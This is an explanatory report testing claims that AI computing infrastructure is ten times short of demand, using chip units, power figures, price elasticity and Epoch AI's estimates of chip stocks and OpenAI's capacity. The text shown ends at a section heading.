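# Is AI infrastructure ten times short of demand? Scaling laws, supply and how to test the claim

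## AI computing power and how it is measured

AI infrastructure consists of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, the data centres that house the chips, and the electricity that powers them. Many people who build and sell AI systems believe the world has far too little of the computing power, or compute, that this infrastructure provides, and some put the shortfall at a factor of ten or more. Whether they are right depends on how much compute exists and how much people want at a given price. Confusing one unit with another can also produce a tenfold error, so this section begins with the units.

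### What the chips do

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists of billions of numbers, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers. An AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Researchers turned to them for AI around 2010 to 2012, which let AI systems grow much larger (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication.

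Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusting its numbers so that it predicts the text better. A recent frontier training run takes around 10²⁶ operations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If every person on Earth did one operation each second, it would take about 400 million years. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run uses less than a quarter of the compute for research and development. The rest goes to experiments, unsuccessful approaches and models that are never released.

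Inference means running a finished model to answer a request or carry out a task. Ostrovsky estimates that a typical chatbot response takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations. At that rate, one training run uses as many operations as a trillion responses, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. AI agents, which work through long tasks such as writing software, use far more operations per request. Demand for training depends on the plans of a few developers, whereas demand for inference depends on how a very large number of customers use the models. Both use much the same chips.

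### Operations, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

People quote compute in three units. Operations measure the total amount of work. H100-equivalents measure capacity, the rate at which a set of chips could do that work. Gigawatts measure the power the chips can draw, and analysts often use them when a company has disclosed its power supply but not its chips.

The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, uses it as a unit of computing power in its database *AI Chip Sales*. Its analysts divide the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. (An 8-bit operation works on numbers of only eight binary digits, which makes it fast but imprecise.) Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3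 million H100-equivalents. The analysts call the unit an imperfect proxy, since it is based on chips' stated specifications.

In practice, chips run well below their rated speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got between 380 and 430 trillion operations a second from each H100 when it trained its largest Llama 3 model. At 400 trillion (4 × 10¹⁴) operations a second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

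The answer depends heavily on which chip speed is used. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Ordinary "dense" training does not use that mode, so its peak speed is half as high. Using the more precise 16-bit numbers that Meta used halves it again.

| Speed assumed for one H100 | Trillion operations a second | Days for 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips |
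|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 2.9 |
| 8-bit, dense (basis of the H100-equivalent) | 1,979 | 5.8 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 11.7 |
| Sustained in real 16-bit training | about 400 | 29 |

The highest figure in the table is ten times the lowest, for the same chips doing the same job. If someone calculates demand using the chips' headline speed and supply using their sustained speed, demand will look ten times larger than supply even when sellers have as many chips as buyers want.

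The sustained share of peak speed also varies from run to run. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion operations a second per H100, or 56% of the dense 16-bit peak, on a small project that needed about 128 chips for five days. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady 21% of peak on Nvidia's newer B300. That is about 470 trillion operations a second, only a little more than Meta got from an H100, although the B300's peak is 2.3 times as high. The two models differed, so this is a poor test of the chips themselves, but it suggests that an H100-equivalent does not reliably deliver the same amount of work everywhere.

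For inference, a count of peak operations can err in the opposite direction, because it leaves out how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory, and writing out an answer depends heavily on that speed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* published an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. An analyst who converted this year's agent workload into chips at last year's rate would overstate the number of chips required by a factor of nearly two.

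Electricity figures also depend on which equipment they include. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. On the assumptions in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure per chip rises to 1,275 watts with its share of the whole server, and to about 1,450 with the other computing equipment in the building, a total known as IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* by default adds 20% for cooling and other overheads at hyperscalers (the companies that own very large cloud data centres) and 40% elsewhere. The cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore has a capacity of 70 megawatts counting only the chips, 145 megawatts of IT power, or roughly 175 to 200 megawatts for the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

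The amount of compute a gigawatt supports also depends on the chips it powers. With the same power assumptions, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 GB200s, a later Nvidia chip that draws more electricity. Each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the GB200s provide 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Real fleets mix chip generations. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud services is close, at 1.64 million.

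Because newer chips do more work per watt, compute grows faster in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months in computing capacity and every ten months in power, or grown about 3.3 times and 2.3 times a year. The ratio of these growth rates is 1.4, consistent with the roughly 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. OpenAI shows the same pattern, as its computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 while its power capacity tripled, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

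Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% range from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. The cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, and Epoch AI uses a constant $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including buildings. A forecast in dollars or gigawatts will therefore show slower growth than a forecast in operations, even when both describe the same construction plans.

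### Why scaling laws led developers to buy chips

A scaling law describes how a language model's prediction error falls as the compute used to train it increases. Researchers find it by training a series of models with increasing amounts of compute and measuring each one's error on text it has not seen. The errors follow a smooth curve, which researchers can extend to estimate the error of a much larger training run. Each further improvement of the same size takes more additional compute than the one before.

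This makes a very large purchase less risky for a developer. For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta's engineers could forecast Llama 3's performance on the ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions, before pretraining (the main stage of training) began. Developers have acted on such forecasts. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as "betting that computing power will remain important", with hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data centre investments. These investments are still risky because a model that predicts text better may not earn back its cost.

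A developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model of a chosen quality would take. The law doesn't show whether anyone would pay for that compute, and many arguments for a shortage mistakenly assume that someone would.

### Shortage, price and the shortfall ratio

In economics, a shortage exists when buyers want more than sellers offer at the current price. A researcher's calculation that a certain model would take 10²⁸ operations is an estimate of need, and a company's announcement of a ten-gigawatt campus is a statement of ambition. Neither is enough to establish a shortage, because neither specifies a price. The price matters because most people would want more compute if it were free.

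A shortage usually ends when the price rises and some buyers drop out or make do with less. It lasts only if something holds the price down, such as a long contract or a flat monthly subscription. Epoch AI expects this kind of adjustment in a "compute crunch", with the price of access to the most capable models going up and everyday users shifting to smaller, cheaper ones. Once prices had adjusted, compute would be scarce and expensive, but there would be no shortage in the economist's sense.

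How far the price has to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by 1%. Suppose customers rent a million H100-hours a day at $2.00 an hour, and the elasticity is 2. If the price rises 1%, to $2.02, they will rent about 2% less, or 980,000 hours. These changes compound, so doubling the price would leave a quarter of the original demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, which describes buyers who can hardly do without the computing power, doubling the price would leave about 70%.

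The shortfall ratio is the compute demanded divided by the compute supplied, at a stated price and date. Imagine that at $2 an hour customers want 15 million H100-equivalents and owners have 10 million to rent out. The ratio is 1.5. Now keep the supply fixed and the elasticity at 2, and change only the price:

- At $2.45 an hour, customers want 10 million, the ratio is 1 and there is no shortage.
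- At 77 cents an hour, customers want 100 million and the ratio is 10.

In this imaginary market, a tenfold shortfall exists only at a price at which nobody is selling. Conversely, if compute were ten times short at today's price and the elasticity were 2, the price would have to rise about 3.2 times (the square root of ten) to balance the market. At an elasticity of 1 it would have to rise tenfold, and at 0.5 a hundredfold. At these elasticities, a claim of a tenfold shortage implies that sellers are charging less than a third of the price that would balance the market, and perhaps far less. This is a strong claim that can be tested against actual prices.

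### Gaps in levels and differences in growth

Analysts often state growth in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude.

Those two numbers are growth rates, and the size of a shortage can't be calculated from growth rates alone. If demand and supply start out equal, and demand then grows fivefold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, the ratio of demand to supply doubles every year and passes ten after about three years and four months. A market could also be ten times short today and stay that way for a decade if demand and supply grew at the same rate.

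The two rates also describe different things, the training of a single model and the output of the whole chip industry. The training run in the worked example used 100,000 H100s for a month, less than 1% of the more than 13 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia alone had sold by the end of 2025. Training runs could therefore grow faster than chip production for several years by taking up a larger share of the chips. For inference, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, "appears to be growing much faster than supply". If they are right, a gap will open or widen unless prices rise or growth slows, but the difference in growth rates does not by itself show how large any gap is today.

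## Establishing which shortfall is claimed

Public statements about a shortage of AI compute imply shortfall ratios from 1.2 to 1,000. The range is wide because the speakers measure four different things. Some compare what customers want to buy at current prices with what suppliers can deliver. Some compare a company's building plans with what the company has today. Others imagine how people might one day use AI and estimate the capacity that would require. A fourth group compares how fast demand and supply are growing, which does not give a shortfall ratio.

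| Statement | Demand | Supply | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, August 2026 | about $820 billion of equipment next year | about $700 billion | 1.2 | Orders and deliveries |
| Jefferies, June 2026 | 21.1 gigawatts in 2025 | 8.9 gigawatts opened in 2025 | 2.4 | Orders and deliveries |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | 30 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | 16 | A company's target and its present capacity |
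| Greg Brockman, September 2025 | 10 billion GPUs | about 20 million H100-equivalents | 500 | A vision and the world's present stock |
| Howden, November 2026 | growth of 19% a year | growth of 2% a year | none (19 ÷ 2 = 9.5) | Growth rates |

### Orders that suppliers cannot fill

Nvidia's statement comes closest to what an economist means by a shortage. On the company's earnings call in August 2026, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year". She expected growth of only about 70%, because Nvidia's suppliers could not make enough. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, takes her to mean that revenue would double if supply allowed. Financial analysts expect revenue of $411 billion for the current fiscal year. On that reading, customers would want $822 billion of equipment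 next year, and Nvidia would deliver $699 billion. The gap would be $123 billion, and demand would be about 1.2 times supply (2.0 ÷ 1.7).

Kress's wording could also imply a larger ratio. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on the same call that the company had grown 100% this year. If Kress meant that the growth rate would double, to 200%, customers would want three times this year's revenue, and the ratio would be 3.0 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.8. A ratio of ten would require customers to want $7 trillion of Nvidia equipment in a single year. That is nine times the $770 billion that the investment bank Jefferies expects hyperscalers to invest in 2026, according to the news agency ANI's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply by 12 GW* (2026).

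Even the lower ratio may be too high. A forecast does not commit a customer to buy, and Nvidia helps fund some customers' purchases. The forecasts also depend on prices, and Martin found that some resellers of Nvidia's systems are preparing for price increases. If the ratio is 1.2, a price rise of about 8% would close the gap at an elasticity of 2, and a rise of about 38% would close it at an elasticity of 0.5.

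Jefferies looks at data centres rather than chips. Its analysts estimated that 8.9 gigawatts of capacity became operational worldwide in 2025, while demand reached 21.1 gigawatts, 2.4 times as much. Both numbers must be additions for that year, not totals, because the world's data centres had a combined capacity of 84 gigawatts in 2025, according to the BloombergNEF figures in City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*.

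The same shortage looks much smaller when measured against the total. Jefferies estimates that builders failed to deliver 20.4 gigawatts of capacity between 2021 and 2025, about 12 of them in 2025 alone. If customers wanted all of that on top of the 84 gigawatts they already had, they wanted about 104 gigawatts, or 1.24 times what they had.

Many of those 84 gigawatts serve ordinary websites and company software, so if most of the missing capacity was meant for AI, the ratio for AI alone is higher. But it is very unlikely to be ten. For 20.4 missing gigawatts to produce a tenfold gap, the world's AI data centres would have to total only 2.3 gigawatts, and OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

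Jefferies also has no worldwide order book, so its demand figure is an estimate. Its report cites "chip volume forecasts implying GWs of capacity ahead of feasible data center delivery", so at least some of its case rests on chips that manufacturers will probably ship before there are buildings to put them in. The supply figure is also uncertain. City AM appears to say that world capacity rose by 20% in 2025, which would be about 14 gigawatts. Using that figure instead of 8.9 gigawatts lowers the year's ratio of demand to supply from 2.4 to 1.5.

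### What a company plans to build

*Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025), a profile of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by November 2025. That is about 16 times the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of that year.

This ratio is well above ten, but it compares capacity planned for several years ahead with today's capacity. If OpenAI kept tripling its power capacity every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 30 gigawatts in about two and a half years without ever falling behind its plan. A company can also double this kind of ratio just by doubling its target.

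It isn't clear that OpenAI could pay for all 30 gigawatts, either. Goldman put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion a year, less than a hundredth of the commitments. The rest has to come from future customers or investors, and critics doubt that demand will grow fast enough to justify the spending. If it doesn't, OpenAI will probably buy less, and the demand figure used in the ratio will have been too high.

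OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly set a longer-term aim of 250 gigawatts of capacity, though this figure is unconfirmed. That is about 130 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and three times the capacity of all the world's data centres that year.

### A GPU for every person

The largest ratios come from Brockman. In September 2025 he appeared on CNBC with Altman and Huang and described a future in which AI agents work for people while they sleep. "You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU," he said. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI President teases our 10-billion GPU future* reports that he thought this would take about 10 billion GPUs and called the industry "three orders of magnitude off".

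A shortfall of three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000, would mean that the world had 10 million GPUs at the time. If the stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, the ratio is 500. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Brockman was speaking loosely, so a factor of two hardly matters here. But if everyone is to have a GB200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s, the ratio rises to 1,250.

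Brockman's number is so large mainly because he counts everyone on Earth and gives each person a GPU that nobody else uses. If people share GPUs, each person keeps one busy for a tenth of the day, and use spreads evenly over the 24 hours, one billion GPUs are enough and the ratio is 50. If, in addition, only the roughly one billion people who use ChatGPT each week want such an agent, 100 million GPUs are enough and the ratio is 5. None of these assumptions is obviously less reasonable than Brockman's, and together they reduce the ratio a hundredfold.

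He also gives no price for his vision. Even with GB200 chips, 10 billion H100-equivalents would take about 8,300 gigawatts of IT power. City AM reports that data centres used 500 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, or 1.9% of the world's demand, which implies that the whole world uses about 3,000 gigawatts on average. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the chips and buildings would cost about $320 trillion, more than 200 times what OpenAI has committed to spend. That cost would fall as chips get cheaper and more efficient, but at today's costs hardly anyone could afford a GPU of their own, so there is very little demand for one in the economist's sense.

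In 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Brockman acknowledged to Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that one GPU per person was "a good baseline" but "not in anyone's cards". He thought 10 million GPUs was realistic, or 50 million, or perhaps a little more. One GPU for each of 8 billion people would be 160 times as many as 50 million and 800 times as many as 10 million.

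In the same interview he predicted that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand. This is a much weaker claim than the one about 10 billion GPUs, and it could be true even if demand at today's prices were only 1.1 times supply. He also told Kim that OpenAI has been short of compute for many years, and that its most intense internal discussions are about who gets it. Staff who don't pay for chips have little reason to ask for fewer. Their requests are good evidence that researchers can find uses for more compute, but not good evidence of how much OpenAI would buy at the market price.

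### How a growth rate became a tenfold gap

A figure close to ten appeared in the news in November 2026. The insurance broker Howden found that power to American data centres had grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while electricity grid capacity had grown by 2% a year (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). The first growth rate is 9.5 times the second.

Lisay (2026) covered the finding on 12 November in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*. The article's summary correctly refers to demand outpacing "grid growth" tenfold, but the headline omits "growth". TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, published the same day, states that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times". Because the date and number match, Howden's comparison is the likely source of that claim. If so, a comparison of growth rates became a comparison of size.

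Howden's own figures rule out the second statement. Data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. If their demand for power had been ten times their supply, it would have equalled about half of US grid capacity, and Howden reported no such demand.

If the capacity of the US grid in 2025 is 100 units, data centres use 5 of them. In the following year the grid grows by 2%, or 2 units, and data centres' use grows by 19%, or 0.95 units. The grid therefore adds about twice as much capacity as data centres need for their growth, even though data centres are growing almost ten times as fast.

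At constant rates, this changes slowly. By 2030 the grid would have about 110 units and data centres would need about 12, or 11% of the total. Around then, growth in data centre demand would begin to use all the capacity the grid added, leaving none for factories, electric cars or other users. This would be a serious problem, and it could come sooner. Arshad cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres could use as much as 12% of US electricity by 2028, whereas Howden's long-run rates would bring them to about 8% of capacity by then.

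Howden's estimate for 2030 can serve as a kind of shortfall ratio. For data centres to keep growing at current rates but still take only 5% of grid capacity, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 gigawatts, from other sources such as their own gas turbines. The grid would supply the other 42%, so the data centres would need 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4 times, what they took from it. This ratio depends on the 5% share, which is an assumption and not a physical limit. Howden considers it unlikely that data centres will get that much power from outside the grid.

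Power is still hard to get, because a data centre needs electricity at a particular site by a particular date, and spare capacity in another state doesn't help. Lisay reports that power constraints add as much as 72 months to construction times. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50% to 60% of data centre projects to miss their developers' one-to-two-year timelines. If she is right and the projects are of similar size, 40% to 50% of the planned capacity will open on time, and the ratio of planned to delivered capacity will be between 2 and 2.5. This is a rough calculation from one person's expectation, but it is close to the 2.4 that Jefferies found for 2025.

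### Has anyone measured a gap of ten?

Nvidia, Jefferies and Howden have not claimed a tenfold shortfall. Where their figures imply a ratio, it is between 1.2 and 2.4. OpenAI's figures give ratios of 16 or 500, but only if one looks years ahead. TechRadar does put the gap at ten, but its number is very probably Howden's ratio of growth rates.

The closest thing to a serious claim of a tenfold gap is Brockman's remark about revenue. "If we had 10 [times] more compute," he told Goldman, "I don't know if we'd have 10 [times] more revenue", but he didn't think OpenAI would be far off. This was an offhand guess, and he was defending very large spending commitments at the time. Still, it implies that OpenAI could sell ten times as much at close to its current price. Normally a company that wants to do that has to cut its price. At an elasticity of 2, the price would have to fall by about 68%, and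 revenue would rise only 3.2 times.

Revenue would rise eightfold, for example, only if customers were extremely sensitive to price or OpenAI were already turning away most of the use that people would pay for at its current prices. The first would require an elasticity of about 10, so that a 21% price cut increased use tenfold. The second would mean there was a real shortage of nearly tenfold.

The first explanation is more plausible for one company than for the whole industry, because OpenAI could win customers from Anthropic or Google by charging slightly less. If every developer had ten times the compute, they could not all win customers from each other. So even if Brockman was right about OpenAI, the world might not be ten times short of compute.

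### Four questions to ask

When someone says that AI infrastructure is ten times short of demand, four questions will usually establish what the claim amounts to.

The size of the shortfall depends on which input is measured, because chips, buildings and electricity can each be short while the others are plentiful. If a customer receives a chip and has to store it in a warehouse because no data centre has room for it, Nvidia has met the customer's demand, but Jefferies would still count a shortage of data-centre space. A shortage of one input also limits how much of the others companies can use, so adding the shortages together would count the same unbuilt project several times.

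**At what price?** If the speaker can't name a price, the number is only an estimate of need. A paying customer's forecast is stronger evidence of demand than a survey of what people would like, and a signed contract is stronger evidence than either.

The figures for demand and supply have to be for the same date. At the recent pace of 2.5 times a year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows tenfold in about two and a half years. Comparing demand in mid-2029 with supply at the end of 2026 would therefore show a roughly tenfold gap even if supply kept up with demand throughout.

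The size of the shortfall depends on which supply demand is measured against. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts are 16 times its own capacity at the end of 2025, more than three times what Jefferies estimates the world added that year, and about a third of the capacity of all existing data centres. A claim about the world's AI infrastructure should compare demand with all the AI chips running at the time, whoever owns them.

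## Counting the compute that exists and who uses it

Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from company accounts, executives' statements and press reports. It estimates that they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Calculating a worldwide shortfall ratio means dividing demand for compute by a figure like this, so an error in the figure changes the ratio as much as an error in demand does.

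### From company accounts to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue between Nvidia's chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors, and then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to get the number of chips sold. For example, Nvidia sold $11 billion of Blackwell chips in the quarter ending in January 2025. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that is between 260,000 and 330,000 chips. Each counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total was roughly 650,000 to 830,000 H100-equivalents.

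The assumed prices are the weakest part of this count. H100 prices in press and analyst reports range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some buyers pay for a bare chip and others for a complete server. If the assumed price is 20% too high, the count is 17% too low.

Epoch AI's result can be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low, so the errors partly cancel. In H100-equivalents, Huang's numbers come to 11.5 million and Epoch AI's to about 10.7 million, a difference of 7%.

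Epoch AI has less evidence for other companies. Google buys its TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon it relies mainly on a sales volume the company disclosed, and for China's Huawei on other analysts' estimates. Most of its 90% ranges for individual entries span about a factor of two, and it is least confident in the Amazon figures.

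Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that its related database of chip owners had in effect counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. An error of that size hardly affects a claim about a factor of ten.

The count also doesn't subtract chips that their owners have scrapped. This makes little difference because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Nvidia and Google add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2022 and 2023 together. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total for 2025 would fall by only 8%.

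Chip counts and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million chips by late 2025, with a total computing power of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures matched only because slow older chips and fast newer ones happened to average about one H100 each, which is no longer the case. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts their computing power at 2 million H100-equivalents.

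### From sold chips to running chips

A chip maker records a sale when it delivers a chip, often to a server manufacturer rather than to the company that will use it. Someone then has to build the chip into a server, ship the server to a data centre, install it and connect it to power. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months after delivery to start earning money from hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

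Epoch AI allows for the delay by assuming that the chips running on a given date are those sold up to an earlier date. With a delay of one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million H100-equivalents. With a delay of two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. The delay makes a large difference because sales are growing fast, with around a fifth of the 20 million coming from the last three months of 2025.

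If customers wanted 24 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the shortfall ratio would be 1.2 measured against chips sold, 1.5 with a one-quarter delay and 2.0 with a two-quarter delay.

Evidence on actual delays is sparse, and they vary. In early 2025, overheating in server racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months. Applying a single average delay to all chips can also give a misleading count. Epoch AI illustrates this with an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are used immediately. If cumulative sales had tripled over the year to 20 million chips, a uniform one-year delay would give 6.7 million running chips. The true number would be 11.1 million, because a third of the chips sold that year would already be running.

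Spending is an even earlier signal than sales. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put hyperscalers' 2026 investment at nearly $700 billion and concluded that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that money would pay for about 18 gigawatts. But Axios also notes that some of it goes to leases and power contracts for later years and to maintaining existing systems, so less capacity will open in 2026.

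### How fast the stock has grown

Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The amount of compute sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown statistically insignificant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

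These rates allow a rough count for 2026. If companies sold 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they sold about 19 million more in the first nine months of 2026. That would bring the total to 39 million by the end of September and nearly 50 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million sold by September 2025 would have grown to 42 million by September 2026, which is close to the 39 million above.

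Roughly 39 million H100-equivalents should be running at the end of 2026 if the delay is one quarter, and about 31 million if it is two. These figures are extrapolations and could easily be off by several million. Anyone who divides a demand figure from late 2026 by the 16 million of a year earlier will overstate the shortfall by a factor of about 2.4.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest users of compute, but a ranking of owners leaves them out because they rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies.

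Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five large developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. The last column shows each median estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running if the delay was one quarter.

| Developer | Median (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of running stock |
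|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the running stock. If the delay was two quarters and only 12 million were running, 6.1 million would be about half. But a longer delay would also leave Google and Meta with fewer chips running, which would lower the estimates for their labs. Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably had less than half of the world's compute.

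The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies have many other uses for AI chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI's analysts estimate that DeepMind's work uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but they say this involves "significant guesswork". At Meta, the systems that choose posts and ads for Facebook and Instagram may use about half of the chips.

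Anthropic's figure comes from OpenAI, a competitor with an interest in the comparison. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both can be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's Trainium2 rather than Nvidia's.

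Smaller language-model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and makers of image, video, robotics and biology systems probably use much of the rest. Some of it runs the large developers' models but isn't counted in their totals. For instance, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, and those chips may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

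### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.7 million H100-equivalents

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into a number of chips, Epoch AI needs to know what the power figure covers, which chips OpenAI uses and how much power each one draws.

The analysts think it is 90% likely that OpenAI's figures refer to IT power. If they cover whole sites, the 1.9 gigawatts would support only a little over a million H100-equivalents.

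OpenAI hasn't published a list of its chips. It mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the analysts assume that it keeps its old chips and that each year's additions match the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. On these assumptions, OpenAI had about three Hoppers for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. A Hopper needs about 1,450 watts of IT power and a GB200 about 2,090, so a megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents with that mix.

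Multiplying 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 1.74 million, probably because OpenAI's fleet also includes some older A100s, which do about half as much work per watt as an H100. The total depends heavily on the chip mix, since the same power would support 1.3 million H100-equivalents if OpenAI had only H100s and 2.3 million if it had only GB200s.

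Compute can also be estimated from spending. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud computing. Renting an H100-equivalent all year at $1.95 an hour costs about $17,000, so that budget could cover about 209,000 of them. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, this method gives almost the same answer as the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000 instead of 384,000, so the two estimates can differ by a third even for the company with the best data.

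OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between serving customers and research, which includes training new models. In 2024 a larger share went to research. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000. Divided among roughly a billion users, that is one for every 1,150 people, far short of the one GPU per person that Greg Brockman described.

The split also affects what a shortage at OpenAI means. Customers who ran into usage limits in 2025 were competing for compute with OpenAI's researchers as well as with other customers. Stopping all research would have doubled the compute available to customers, but this was unrealistic because OpenAI would have fallen behind its competitors. If the researchers had as much compute as they wanted, the company as a whole would have been ten times short only if customers wanted 19 times what it could serve.

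### One company's shortage and the world's

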